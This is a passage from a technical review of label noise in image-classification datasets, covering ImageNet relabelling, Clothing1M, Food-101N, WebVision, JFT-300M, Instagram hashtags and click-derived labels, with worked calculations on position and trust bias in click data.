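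Volkov and colleagues conclude that models less reliant on supervised training are more sensitive to label quality. The table alone is not enough to support this, because the multimodal models also start with the lowest accuracy, and a model with more apparent mistakes has more that new labels can reclassify as correct. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that VGG-16, a 2014 network trained only on ImageNet, rose from 71.6% accuracy under the original labels to 79.0% under the ReaL labels. With the same two sets of labels, Volkov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 rose from 71.3% to 77.5%. The two studies treat duplicate classes slightly differently, but a supervised network with nearly the same starting accuracy can clearly gain as much as a language model.

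Better evidence comes from the 2,763 images that have a single correct label different from the original. All three multimodal models are right on about 46% of them, compared with 36% to 37% for the four supervised models, which do much better on the other images. Suggestions from multimodal models during the second pass might have biased the new labels towards those models. But Kisel and colleagues found the same pattern before that pass, with GPT-4o right on 38% of such images and EVA-02 on 27%.

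A likely reason is that supervised models have learned patterns in ImageNet's labels, including which of several objects usually provides the label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* gives the example of "desktop computer", a label whose images usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. If the official label were chosen at random from the correct ones, no classifier could be expected to match it more than about 30% of the time. EfficientNet-L2 matched it 71% of the time. This skill raises a model's accuracy on the original labels, but under ReImageNet a model that names the monitor scores just as well.

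A language model's score depends on how it is asked to classify the image. Volkov and colleagues let the models describe the picture freely, then used a program to choose the class name closest in meaning. In Kisel and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 70.9% on the original labels with this method. It scored 76.4% when the prompt listed all 1,000 classes and the program was used only for answers outside the list. This 5.5-point difference is about as large as the gains from relabelling.

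### Test sets derived from ImageNet

Several other test sets depend on ImageNet. ImageNet-C consists of distorted copies of the validation images, so it has the same wrong labels. Others use new images with ImageNet's class list. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs collected by closely following the original procedure, ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that an earlier network misclassified, and ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 drawings. New images do not remove the overlapping classes or the rule of one label per image.

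Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in these sets without relabelling them. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and the larger SigLIP 2 gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer contradicted the official label. Because two models can agree on a wrong answer, they subtracted the rate at which the same pair contradicted ReImageNet's labels.

| Test set | Images on which the models agree | Answer contradicts the test set's label | Answer contradicts ReImageNet | Estimated wrong labels |
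|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 6,801 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 (4.4% of the set) |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2,861 (5.6%) |

For ImageNet-V2, for example, the calculation is (0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 = 436.

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they leave out all the images on which the models disagree. The figures are lower bounds only if the models are as reliable on the new images as on ImageNet. This is doubtful for photographs selected because a network failed on them, and for drawings, since every model in their study did worse on toys, drawings and other imitations than on ordinary objects. The subtraction also compares ReImageNet, which accepts any correct class, with derived sets that mostly accept only one. When two models both name a second object in the picture, their agreement will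 therefore count as evidence of a wrong label.

For the same reason, contradiction rates 1.7 to 5.8 times higher do not support Volkov and colleagues' conclusion that the derived sets "amplify" ImageNet's errors. The figures compare uncorrected labels in the derived sets with corrected labels in ImageNet. A direct check of ImageNet-A is evidence against amplification. Guo had one annotator label a sample of its images without seeing the official labels, and estimated that 10% of the official labels are wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), compared with 11.1% for ImageNet itself by ReImageNet's standard.

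## Labels taken from sellers' text and search keywords

ImageNet's crowd workers rejected many of the images that its searches returned. Most training images in Clothing1M, Food-101N and WebVision did not go through this check, and their labels came directly from sellers' text or search keywords. When people later checked samples, they judged between a fifth and two fifths of the labels wrong.

### What sellers' words get wrong

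Clothing1M takes each picture's label from the seller's text, which had to name exactly one of 14 classes. To find out how reliable these labels were, Xiao, Xia and colleagues refined the labels of 72,409 pictures by hand in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (2015). The label from the seller's text matched the manual label for 61.54% of the pictures that had both.

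*Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, a 2021 comparison of clean and noisy labels, puts the number of such pictures at about 37,000. With a sample that large, chance would move the 61.54% accuracy figure by only about half a percentage point. The manual labels are a bigger source of uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues don't describe how they chose the pictures or mention a second check of the labels. If the labellers could see the seller's word, they may have accepted some doubtful labels, and the true accuracy would then be lower than 61.54%.

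Accuracy varies enormously between classes. The table gives the results for seven of them:

| True class | Seller's word correct | Most common wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| Shawl | 92% | none above a few percent |
| Hoodie | 67% | jacket (16%) |
| Jacket | 51% | windbreaker (26%) |
| Chiffon | 46% | shirt (20%) |
| Vest | 46% | dress (27%) |
| Knitwear | 42% | sweater (26%) |
| Sweater | 11% | knitwear (62%) |

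Confusion between sweaters and knitwear accounts for only a small part of the noise. Most sweaters are knitted, so calling one "knitwear" is hardly a mistake, but sweaters make up only 5.5% of the checked pictures and knitwear 3.8%. Merging the two classes would therefore raise the overall label accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points, to about 66%.

The word "sweater" is also more likely to appear on knitwear (26%) than on actual sweaters (11%). The proof that confident learning finds all label errors requires each label to be most likely on members of its own class, so it does not apply here.

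The one-word rule removes text that mentions several classes, but it keeps text whose only class word is wrong. Xiao and colleagues suggest that sellers have their own habits of naming clothes, so similar garments get the same wrong word. In their example, the hoodies that sellers called "windbreaker" or "jacket" look alike. Xiao and colleagues call such errors "confusing noise" and distinguish them from "pure random noise", which arises when the text belongs to a different picture or the software extracts the wrong word.

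Their experiments support the idea that the errors depend on the picture. They trained one network with a noise model that used only the true class, and another with a noise model that also used the picture. The second scored 78.24% on the manually labelled test pictures, against 76.22% for the first. The two did about equally well on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise that depended only on the true class.

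### A network can be right more often than its labels

*Product Image Recognition with Guidance Learning and Noisy Supervision* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2019) lists results for ResNet-50, a standard network, on Clothing1M's manually labelled test set. The first two results come from earlier work. In every case the network was pretrained on ImageNet.

| Further training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
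| One million pictures with sellers' words | 68.94% |
| About 50,000 pictures with manual labels | 75.19% |
| Both sets mixed, no special method | 71.61% |
| Both sets mixed, guidance learning | 75.76% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on the manual labels | 80.31% |

In the first row, the network agrees with the manual labels more often than its training labels do, by about seven points. This is possible because a network can learn the most common label for each kind of picture and ignore the rest. In Clothing1M, the most common label is the correct one for every class except sweater. A network that recognised every garment and always gave its most common label would therefore be right on 94.5% of pictures, even though 38% of its training labels were wrong.

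The noise still does a lot of damage, since 50,000 manual labels were more useful than a million labels taken from sellers' text. This is probably partly because the errors are consistent. If most sellers call a certain style of hoodie a windbreaker, the usual label for that style is wrong, and more pictures from the same sellers won't help.

How the two kinds of label are combined also affects accuracy. Xiao and colleagues repeated the manually labelled pictures until there were half as many of them as of the others, and AlexNet, an older and weaker network, reached about 75% accuracy with the combined data. Without the repetition, the manually labelled pictures made up about 5% of the data, and accuracy was significantly lower, worse than when training on those pictures alone.

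Guidance learning trains a first network on all the data, then trains a second on labels that combine each seller's label with the first network's prediction. The final fine-tuning adds another 4.6 points. The same project labelled the test set, so some of that gain may come from learning the manual labellers' conventions, such as how they distinguished sweaters from knitwear.

These results have changed little. Jiang and colleagues reached 74.3% in 2020 using only sellers' words. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 74.16% without the 50,000 manual training labels, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports 69.97% by changing only the loss function. With manual labels, *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) reaches 80.23%, slightly below the 80.38% another method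 had reached by 2017.

Models can also correct many of the training labels. The network in *Deep Self-Learning From Noisy Labels* (2019) raised the share of correct labels from 61.74% to 77.36% by replacing labels taken from sellers' text with its own as it trained.

### How clean are the clean test labels?

A plateau near 80% could mean that the remaining pictures are hard, the methods are poor, or some test labels are wrong. There seems to be no published audit of Clothing1M's 10,526 test labels, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

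Clothing1M's test labels may contain errors, because several of the classes overlap and whoever labelled the images had to choose one class for a knitted sweater or a chiffon shirt. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) describes a manual review of two other well-known datasets, which found mistakes that apparently nobody had reported before. The review checked 180 suspicious labels in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and 150 in CIFAR-100. These were only 0.3% of each training set, so the review gives no overall error rate, and it is not direct evidence about Clothing1M.

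A useful estimate of the error rate in the test labels would not be expensive. If two people independently relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures without seeing the existing labels, and 10% of those labels were wrong, the sampling error would be about two percentage points. Until someone does this, differences of a percentage point or less between methods on Clothing1M are hard to interpret, because a method could gain that much by matching the labellers' mistakes.

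### Food-101N and WebVision, labelled by search term

Food-101N has the same 101 food classes as an older dataset, Food-101. Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *CleanNet*, collected 310,000 pictures for Food-101N from Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor, and used the class names as labels. They avoided the website that had supplied Food-101's pictures. People then marked 60,000 of the labels as right or wrong, and the estimated accuracy is 80%.

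WebVision uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes but has many more pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, turned the class names into 1,631 search terms and collected about 2.4 million training pictures, some 980,000 from Google and the rest from Flickr. They searched for "crane bird" and "crane truck" separately because "crane" can mean either a bird or a machine. Their companion paper, *WebVision Challenge* (2017), explains that they dropped "loggerhead", a name for a turtle, because it is also the name of a bird.

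To measure the noise in WebVision, researchers chose 200 pictures per class at random and asked three crowd workers whether each label was correct. At least two workers accepted 66% of the labels, only one accepted roughly 14%, and all three rejected about 20%. The noise rate is therefore about 20% if a label counts as wrong only when all three workers reject it, and 34% if two rejections are enough. A majority accepted the label for 199 of the 200 "tractor" pictures, but for only 24 of the 200 "lighter" pictures.

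| Dataset | Source of the label | Pictures people checked | Question they answered | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M | Seller's text | About 37,000 | Which of 14 classes is it? | 38.5% |
| Food-101N | Search term | 60,000 | Is this label right? | About 20% |
| WebVision | Search term | 200,000 | Is this label right? | 20% to 34% |

The table probably exaggerates the difference between sellers' text and search terms. Only Clothing1M's checkers had to name the class themselves. The others judged one proposed label at a time, and ImageNet's history suggests that people accept too many labels that way. If Clothing1M's checkers had been asked a yes-or-no question, many would presumably have accepted "knitwear" for a sweater.

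WebVision's figures also give every class equal weight, although the training set has between 300 and more than 10,000 pictures per class. If the large classes are noisier than the small ones, the share of wrong labels is higher in the training set than in the sample.

In one set of WebVision checks, Lee and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet instead of human checkers. They accepted a label if it was among the network's five most likely classes, and they call the results "pseudo-verification labels". Any noise rate calculated from these would depend on the network's predictions and could be too low or too high. A wrong label can easily make the top five when the classes are similar, while a correct label is rejected if the network doesn't recognise an unusual picture. The network had also learned from ImageNet's training labels, including their errors.

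The search-term labels are good enough to train useful networks. A plain ResNet-50 scored 81.44% on Food-101's test pictures after training on Food-101N, and 81.67% after training on Food-101. Food-101N has about 248,000 correctly labelled pictures, more than three times as many as Food-101's training set. The extra pictures roughly made up for Food-101N's some 62,000 wrong labels and for its pictures coming from different websites than Food-101's.

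WebVision's builders trained AlexNet separately on WebVision and ImageNet, which have the same classes, and tested each model on both datasets. For WebVision, they tested on images that the crowd workers had accepted.

| Training set | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on WebVision |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.28 million pictures | 56.79% | 52.58% |
| WebVision, 2.44 million pictures | 47.55% | 57.03% |

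Each network did better on test pictures collected in the same way as its training pictures. Noisy labels are therefore not the only reason the WebVision network did badly on ImageNet. A study that trains on WebVision and tests only on ImageNet will underestimate what the network has learned.

### Search errors against random flips

Each of these datasets has only one noise rate, so researchers can't use them to measure how accuracy changes with the rate. Jiang and colleagues therefore built training sets with ten different shares of real search errors and compared them with sets that had the same shares of random errors.

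They started with Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models, and treated both as clean. They searched Google for each class, mostly by name but partly with existing pictures, and had three to five people judge whether each result showed the class. These people made about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 pictures, and found that about 67,000 of the pictures (32%) did not show the class searched for.

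To create 20% search noise, they replaced 20% of the pictures in each class with wrong search results for that class and left the labels unchanged. To create 20% random noise, they kept the original pictures and changed 20% of the labels to other classes chosen at random. The next table shows the accuracy of a standard network trained from scratch, on clean test pictures at the end of training.

| Share of wrong labels | Mini-ImageNet, random flips | Mini-ImageNet, search errors | Cars, random flips | Cars, search errors |
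|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.8% | 68.5% | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| 5% | 70.7% | 66.6% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| 10% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| 15% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 77.9% | 86.3% |
| 20% | 58.0% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| 30% | 50.7% | 56.5% | 62.6% | 80.2% |
| 40% | 43.5% | 54.7% | 37.2% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 36.4% | 51.7% | 14.0% | 70.3% |
| 60% | 26.0% | 49.0% | 6.8% | 66.2% |
| 80% | 14.0% | 39.8% | 1.3% | 43.0% |

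The two Mini-ImageNet columns start at different accuracies partly because the set with random flips has 60,000 pictures and the set with search errors has 50,000. Even so, search errors did much less harm than random flips. At 40% noise, search errors lowered the network's accuracy by 14 points on both datasets, while random flips lowered it by 29 points on Mini-ImageNet and 53 on Stanford Cars.

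Wrong search results may do less harm than random label flips because they do little to blur the boundaries between the classes in the test set, as with the search terms for CIFAR-10. The wrong results for "ladybug", for example, include flies and other insects, which look similar but belong to none of Mini-ImageNet's classes. A random flip might put the label "ladybug" on a picture of a hotdog, which contradicts what the network learns from the correctly labelled hotdogs.

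Search errors are also harder to filter out, probably because they resemble the class. Jiang and colleagues' own training method, MentorMix, gives more weight to pictures whose labels the network fits easily, and blends pairs of pictures and their labels. At 50% noise, its best accuracy during training was 16.3 points higher than that of standard training with random flips, but only 2.4 points higher with search errors. At 80% noise, search errors became the more harmful kind for MentorMix, which reached 50.2% with them and 59.9% with random flips.

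Stopping training early also helps less with search errors than with random flips. With 40% of labels flipped at random on Mini-ImageNet, the network's accuracy peaked at 56.9% and then fell to 43.5%. With search errors, it fell from 64.5% to 54.7%, and on Stanford Cars it barely fell.

Jiang and colleagues recommend starting from a network trained on clean data. On Stanford Cars, this raised the final accuracy from 76.9% to 81.4% when 40% of the images were search errors. Their Mini-ImageNet results exaggerate the benefit, because the starting network had already been trained on the same 100 classes in ImageNet, with much better labels.

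The experiment does not isolate what makes search errors milder than random flips, because pictures mislabelled by search look more like the class, mostly fall outside the class list, and come from the web rather than the original dataset. Jiang and colleagues found similar results when every training picture came from the web, so a mismatch between web pictures and the original ones is not the main explanation. They did not test flips between similar classes, which would have helped to separate the effects of the other two differences.

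### What this means for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random flips

Many studies flip labels at random in MNIST or CIFAR-10. Search errors would probably reduce accuracy less than random flips at the same rate, so the accuracy they measure at, say, 40% noise does not predict the accuracy on a dataset with 40% search errors. Real noise is not always milder, however, since the crowd errors in CIFAR-10N reduced accuracy more than artificial ones.

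Randomly flipped labels imitate MNIST's own errors especially poorly. They include clear 1s labelled 8, which NIST's checkers would have caught, whereas the doubtful labels that remain in MNIST are mostly on ambiguous shapes.

The choice of noise matters even more when researchers compare training methods. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* reports a gain of more than 11 points over the best earlier result on CIFAR-100 with 40% artificial asymmetric noise. On Clothing1M, the same method beat its closest competitor by 0.9 points. A large gain on artificial noise is therefore weak evidence that a method will help much with labels taken from sellers' text or search keywords.

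Methods for finding wrong labels also perform differently depending on the type of noise, the number of classes and the length of training, according to tests by Pickler and colleagues on both artificial and real errors. In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) developed a filter that estimated the noise rate well on CIFAR-100 with randomly flipped labels, even with only a few labelled pictures per class. The filter is part of a system that chooses which pictures to label next. They modified that system for instance-dependent noise because pictures that are hard to label tend to resemble one another.

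## Labels inferred from hashtags, clicks and other user behaviour

Companies with popular services can use their users' behaviour to label far more images than the shopping and search datasets contain. Google, Facebook and Microsoft have each built a training set this way, and the sets range from 40 million to 3.5 billion images. Besides containing wrong labels, these sets lack most of the correct ones, because users rarely name or click everything that would fit. Clicks also depend on which images the search engine showed.

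### JFT-300M

Google's JFT-300M has 300 million images, 375 million labels and 18,291 categories. According to *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017), it derives from the data behind Google's image search. An algorithm selected the image-label pairs most likely to be right from more than a billion candidates, using a mixture of raw web signals, connections between web pages and user feedback. The paper doesn't specify the kind of feedback, though clicks on search results seem likely.

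They estimate that about 20% of the remaining labels are wrong, but don't describe a sample or a checking procedure. Some errors come from words with two uses. For example, pictures of tortoises get mixed up with pictures of tortoise-shell glasses.

Sun and colleagues could not estimate how many correct labels were missing from JFT-300M, because that requires comparing images with all 18,291 categories, which nobody had done. Checking whether an existing label is wrong requires only looking at the image and that label.

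A separate test set of 14,000 densely annotated images gives a rough idea of how many labels JFT-300M is missing. The test images have about 37 labels each, drawn from 6,000 of the same categories. JFT-300M averages 1.25 labels per image, of which about one is right. If its images are similar to those in the test set, it has fewer than 3% of the correct labels. The true share could be higher, because the dense labels may include broad categories as well as narrow ones. Sun and colleagues used a hierarchy to fill in some of the broad labels before training, so that an image labelled "apple" also counted as "fruit".

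They treated all other absent labels as negatives. If an image were missing 36 correct labels, only about 0.2% of its negatives would be wrong, but there would be 36 wrong negatives for every correct positive label. The damage depends on which labels are missing. Suppose a random 3% of the images that show sky have the label "sky". A network would learn to give such images a probability of about 3%, which is far too low but still higher than for images without sky. If the label instead appears only when the sky is the main subject, the network learns a narrower meaning of "sky", and more images labelled the same way won't correct this.

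Despite these problems, JFT-300M was useful for pretraining, in which a network learns from one dataset before further training on another. A ResNet-101 network reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT-300M, compared with 77.5% without it. Sun and colleagues also found that performance on object detection and other tasks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining images.

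### Instagram hashtags

People add hashtags to make their pictures searchable, so a hashtag often describes something prominent in the image. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) contrasts #cat, which usually describes the picture, with #repost, which doesn't. The same hashtag can refer to different things, and people leave most of what is visible untagged.

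In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) trained networks at Facebook on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. They chose a list of hashtags, downloaded images that had at least one of them, merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and discarded hashtags that were not on the list. With the longest list, which had about 17,000 hashtags, images kept roughly two each. The training target divided the probability equally between an image's hashtags. For a photo tagged #dog and #beach, the network was trained to give each a probability of one half and every other hashtag zero, even if the photo also showed a ball.

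Mahajan and colleagues considered the noise in hashtags difficult to characterise exactly, so they added more noise and measured the effect rather than measuring how many hashtags were wrong. They replaced a share of the hashtags on a billion images with others drawn at random, weighted by how common each was, and pretrained a network on the result. They then froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labels, since retraining the whole network might have hidden the effect of the added noise.

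When Mahajan and colleagues replaced 10% of the hashtags in their training data, accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%, and when they replaced 25%, it fell by around 2%. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that replacing half lowered accuracy by between 7.31% and 14.29%, depending on the number of ImageNet classes in the test. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that label noise may be a limited problem for networks trained on billions of images. They suggest that the networks were robust to noise because they were too small to fit so much data fully.

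The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that moderate amounts of extra random noise do little harm. If 40% of the original hashtags were already irrelevant, replacing a quarter of all hashtags would raise the noise rate from 40% to 55%. If only 10% were irrelevant, it would rise from 10% to 32.5%. Nobody knows which starting rate is closer to the real one, and the experiment cannot show how much better the network would have been with clean hashtags.

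As with sellers' text, errors that most users share do not average out, however many images there are. Training the final classifier on ImageNet's labels partly compensates for them. If people tag both cats and cars #jaguar, the network may still learn to recognise the shapes of both, and the classifier can then learn to tell them apart. A product that used the predicted hashtags directly would lack this correction.

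Other choices mattered more than a moderate amount of added noise. A few hashtags are extremely common, and using the rarer ones more often in training raised accuracy by 5% to 6%, although Mahajan and colleagues tested this on a smaller network. The best list of hashtags depended on the test. For a given number of images, a list of about 1,500 hashtags matched to ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes worked best on those classes, but the list of 17,000 was about 7% better on a version with 9,000 classes. As one would expect, hashtags for concrete things, such as #eiffeltower, were easier to predict than less concrete ones, such as #party.

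Pretraining on nearly a billion images with the matched hashtags raised a network's ImageNet accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2%, and a larger network reached 85.4%. But hashtags don't show where in the picture an object is. On a task that involved locating points on people's bodies, the network pretrained on Instagram scored 65.3%, against 67.0% for one pretrained on ImageNet.

### Clickture, a year of image searches

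Microsoft's Clickture comes from one year of clicks on a commercial image search engine. *Clickage* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a table with 212.3 million rows, each containing an image, a query and the number of times users clicked that image after typing that query. The query serves as the image's label and the click count as a rough measure of confidence. The table covers 40 million images and 73.6 million different queries, so the average query has fewer than three clicked images.

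Hua and colleagues mention several sources of error. Users click on strange images that have nothing to do with the query. A search engine corrects a misspelt query before finding images, so the misspelling becomes a label. Some queries, such as "cool stuff", have no consistent visual meaning.

A higher click count should make a label more reliable, but requiring more clicks leaves fewer examples. Hua and colleagues trained classifiers for 6,891 popular queries, and the classifiers almost always did better when the training images needed only one click instead of two. This is weak evidence that the extra labels were good, because the test labels also came from clicks.

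They judge the labels to be more accurate than raw search results or Flickr tags but less accurate than manual labels, without giving an error rate. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2015) measured the accuracy of labels for a related task in *Automatic Image Dataset Construction from Click-through Logs Using Deep Neural Network*. For each category, they collected the images that users had clicked after any query containing the category's name or a similar word. People then checked 15,000 of these images and found that 42.3% showed the right category.

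This figure probably understates the accuracy of the original labels. Since "boxer" was one of the words similar to "dog", an image clicked after the query "boxer shorts" would count as a wrongly labelled dog even though it matched the query. In *Reliability and effectiveness of clickthrough data for automatic image annotation* (2010), Tsikrika, Diou and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs from the Belgian news agency Belga. They used 101 days of search logs, mostly from journalists, and checked by hand whether clicked photos showed the class. The next table also includes earlier studies that they cite.

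| Clicked items | Share that people judged right |
|---|---|
| Web pages, one study | 39%, plus 29% partly relevant |
| Web pages, another study | 52% |
| Images in a search engine | 88% |
| Belga photos, query identical to the class name | 84% |
| Belga photos, also including those linked through shared queries | 28% |
| Clickture images, pooled over similar words | 42.3% |

The 84% is an average that gives equal weight to each of the nine classes that had any such clicks. Pooling all 645 images lowers it to about 75%, because labels in the two largest classes, both about football, were less accurate than those in most of the others. The last Belga figure comes from a method that spreads labels between images. If users clicked the same photo in searches for "fire" and for "flames", every photo clicked for "flames" also gets the label "fire". This provides many more images, but most of their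 labels are wrong.

Clicks on images seem more reliable than clicks on web pages. Smith, Brien and Ashman (2012), in *Evaluating implicit judgments from image search clickthrough data*, attribute this to thumbnails, which show users most of what they will get, and to a less obvious order of results. They also found evidence that the search engine's precision affects the accuracy of the clicks.

Automatic filtering can remove many of the errors. Bai and colleagues trained a network on part of Clickture to measure how well an image matches a word, then kept only the images that closely matched their category. This raised the share of correct images from 42.3% to 95.2%. Filtering worked less well when many users used a word in a second sense. In the category "jordan", which the researchers intended for the basketball player Michael Jordan, only 72% of the images were correct, because many showed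 Jordan shoes.

They also built a filtered set for CIFAR-10's ten classes. A network trained on it misclassified 5.4% of test images produced the same way, but 37.0% of CIFAR-10's test images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 10.7% of those images. As with WebVision and ImageNet, the gap reflects differences in the pictures as well as the labels.

### Why a worse image can get more clicks

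Clicks are biased as well as noisy, and an image's position on the results page is a major source of the bias. The examination model describes this in its simplest form:

P(click) = P(seen at this position) × P(relevant)

Here "relevant" means that a user who saw the image would want to click it. Suppose that 1,000 people type the same query, and that image A appears first and image B sixth. With invented numbers:

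| | Position | P(seen) | P(relevant) | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 450 |
| Image B | 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 180 |

B is the better image but gets fewer than half as many clicks as A. With a million searches instead of 1,000, the estimates would be more precise, but A would still be ahead.

Clicks alone don't show which results people have seen. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) recorded students' eye movements as well while they used Google's web search. The students had ten tasks, five to find a particular page and five to find a fact, and they chose their own queries. The first phase produced usable eye recordings from 29 students. In the second phase, with 16 students, some got the normal results, some got them with the top two swapped, and others got them in reverse order. None suspected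 a manipulation. Five judges separately ranked the results by how promising they looked, without seeing the original order.

Students mostly read from top to bottom and paid much less attention to results that required scrolling, as the examination model assumes. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. This could have been because Google's first result was usually better, so Joachims and colleagues compared the clicks with the judges' rankings. The table covers searches in which the student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

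| Results shown | More relevant result | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

When the second result was more relevant, students still chose the first in 15 of 24 cases. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias", because users seem to rely on the search engine's judgement. This pattern contradicts the examination model, under which two results that people see equally often should get clicks in proportion to their relevance. The numbers are small, and several searches came from the same student, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

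Users' choices also depended on the other results shown. When Google's order was reversed, students' clicks in the top five positions went to results that the judges ranked lower, with an average rank of 3.27 compared with 2.67 in the other two conditions. A click therefore marks something like the best result the user noticed, which can still be a poor match for the query if everything near the top is poor.

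These results come from text search, and position may affect clicks less on a page of thumbnails. They are still a reason not to treat Clickture's click counts as votes for the best image.

### What no click means

A missing click is even harder to interpret. In the example above, about 9% of the people who didn't click A would have found it relevant, because nearly everyone saw it. For B, the figure is 51%:

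P(relevant | no click) = 0.6 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.18) = 0.51

B had a 60% probability of being relevant to a person before anyone knew whether they had clicked. Learning that they didn't click lowers that probability only to 51%, so labelling B "not relevant" would be a mistake.

A class can be entirely absent from click data. Belga's staff labelled about 1,000 photos by hand for the class "sky" and found it in 145. But in 101 days of searches, no query containing the word "sky" led to a click on any photo in the collection, presumably because journalists look for people and events. If all the unclicked photos served as negative examples, a network would learn that none of them show sky.

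Classifiers need negative examples, which Tsikrika et al. and Hua et al. both chose at random. About 1% of these negatives will be wrong for a class that appears in 1% of the collection, but the same method would produce far too many wrong negatives for a class that appears in 30%.

Joachims and colleagues propose a more careful use of missing clicks. If someone clicks the third result but not the second, they have probably seen both and preferred the third. Each click therefore suggests a preference for that result over every skipped result above it. In the first phase, these inferred preferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The inferred preferences matched the judges' about as often when the results were swapped or reversed.

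But every such comparison favours the lower of two results. A program that reversed the results on each page would satisfy all of them, so they cannot be the only training data. Comparing a clicked result with the unclicked one just below it avoids this problem, but Joachims and colleagues calculate that a user who blindly clicked the first result every time would appear to be right in 62.4% of these comparisons, because Google's order was already fairly good.

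### How a search engine shapes its own labels

Suppose the search engine in the example ranks images by how many clicks they get. A has 450 and B has 180, so A stays first and will get more clicks again next month. If B had started first and A sixth, B would have got 540 clicks and A 150, and B would have stayed first. Whichever image starts at the top stays there, and the clicks make the ranking look right.

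Labels inferred from clicks can come to under-represent whole classes of images, even if no user makes a mistake. If a search engine mostly shows yellow taxis for "taxi", users have few others to click on, and a network trained on those clicks will rank other taxis lower. Those taxis then get even fewer clicks.

This differs from the label noise in a fixed dataset such as Clothing1M, because sellers' habits don't depend on the classifier later trained on their words. With clicks, the errors in one version of a system can influence the training data for the next, and a test set made from new clicks would contain the same errors. To detect the problem, the company needs labels that don't depend on its own ranking, such as human judgements or clicks on images shown in random order.

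### Correcting for position

Inverse propensity weighting is the standard correction for position bias. It divides each click by the probability that the user saw the image, so clicks in rarely seen positions count for more:

| | Clicks | P(seen) | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 450 | 0.9 | 500 |
| Image B | 180 | 0.3 | 600 |

B now comes out ahead, and the weighted clicks match the number of people, out of 1,000, who would have found each image relevant.

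For this method, the company has to estimate how likely people are to see each position. If it assumed 0.4 for sixth place instead of 0.3, B would have only 450 weighted clicks and A would wrongly rank above B. The company can estimate these probabilities by swapping images at random in a small share of searches. A gets 450 clicks in first place and 150 in sixth, so people see the first position three times as often. Ranking the images requires only this ratio. However, the experiment deliberately gives some users worse results.

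Reweighting is less reliable for images that people rarely see. If only 1% of users see an image that 60% would find relevant, 1,000 searches will produce about 6 clicks, each with a weight of 100. By chance there could easily be 3 clicks or 9, which would give a weighted total of 300 or 900 instead of 600. An image that nobody sees has no clicks to reweight, so the search engine has to show it to some users before it can estimate the image's relevance.

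Trust bias also distorts click counts. Suppose three in ten people who see A in first place and don't find it relevant click it anyway. A then gets 585 clicks, or 650 after weighting, and wrongly beats B. Estimating the weights by swapping images would correct much of this effect, but no single weight would be exactly right. The ratio of clicks in first place to clicks in sixth would be 3.9 for A and 3.6 for B, because misplaced trust adds more clicks to a less relevant image.

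Another correction, described in the Yahoo patent *Click-through re-ranking of images and other data* (Thrall, 2009), uses a clicked image's position when calculating users' preferences. *A Noise-aware Click Model for Web Search* (2012) uses human judgements to learn which clicks are likely to be misleading. This could help with errors unrelated to position, such as clicks on strange images. Inverse propensity weighting would leave those errors in place or even magnify them.

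### Few published error rates

Of the three company datasets, only JFT-300M has an overall error rate from its own researchers, and it is a round figure with no published method. Mahajan and colleagues gave no overall error rate for Instagram. The best available figure for Clickture is the 42.3% accuracy reported by Bai and colleagues, which applies to pooled categories, not the original query-image pairs.

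Microsoft's *Overview of MSR-Bing Image Retrieval Challenge* (2013) describes a public competition for which people judged 50 images for each of 1,000 queries in the development set. The test set was the same size. Comparing these judgements with the click counts would show how the accuracy of click-based labels changes with the number of clicks, but the overview does not include this comparison.

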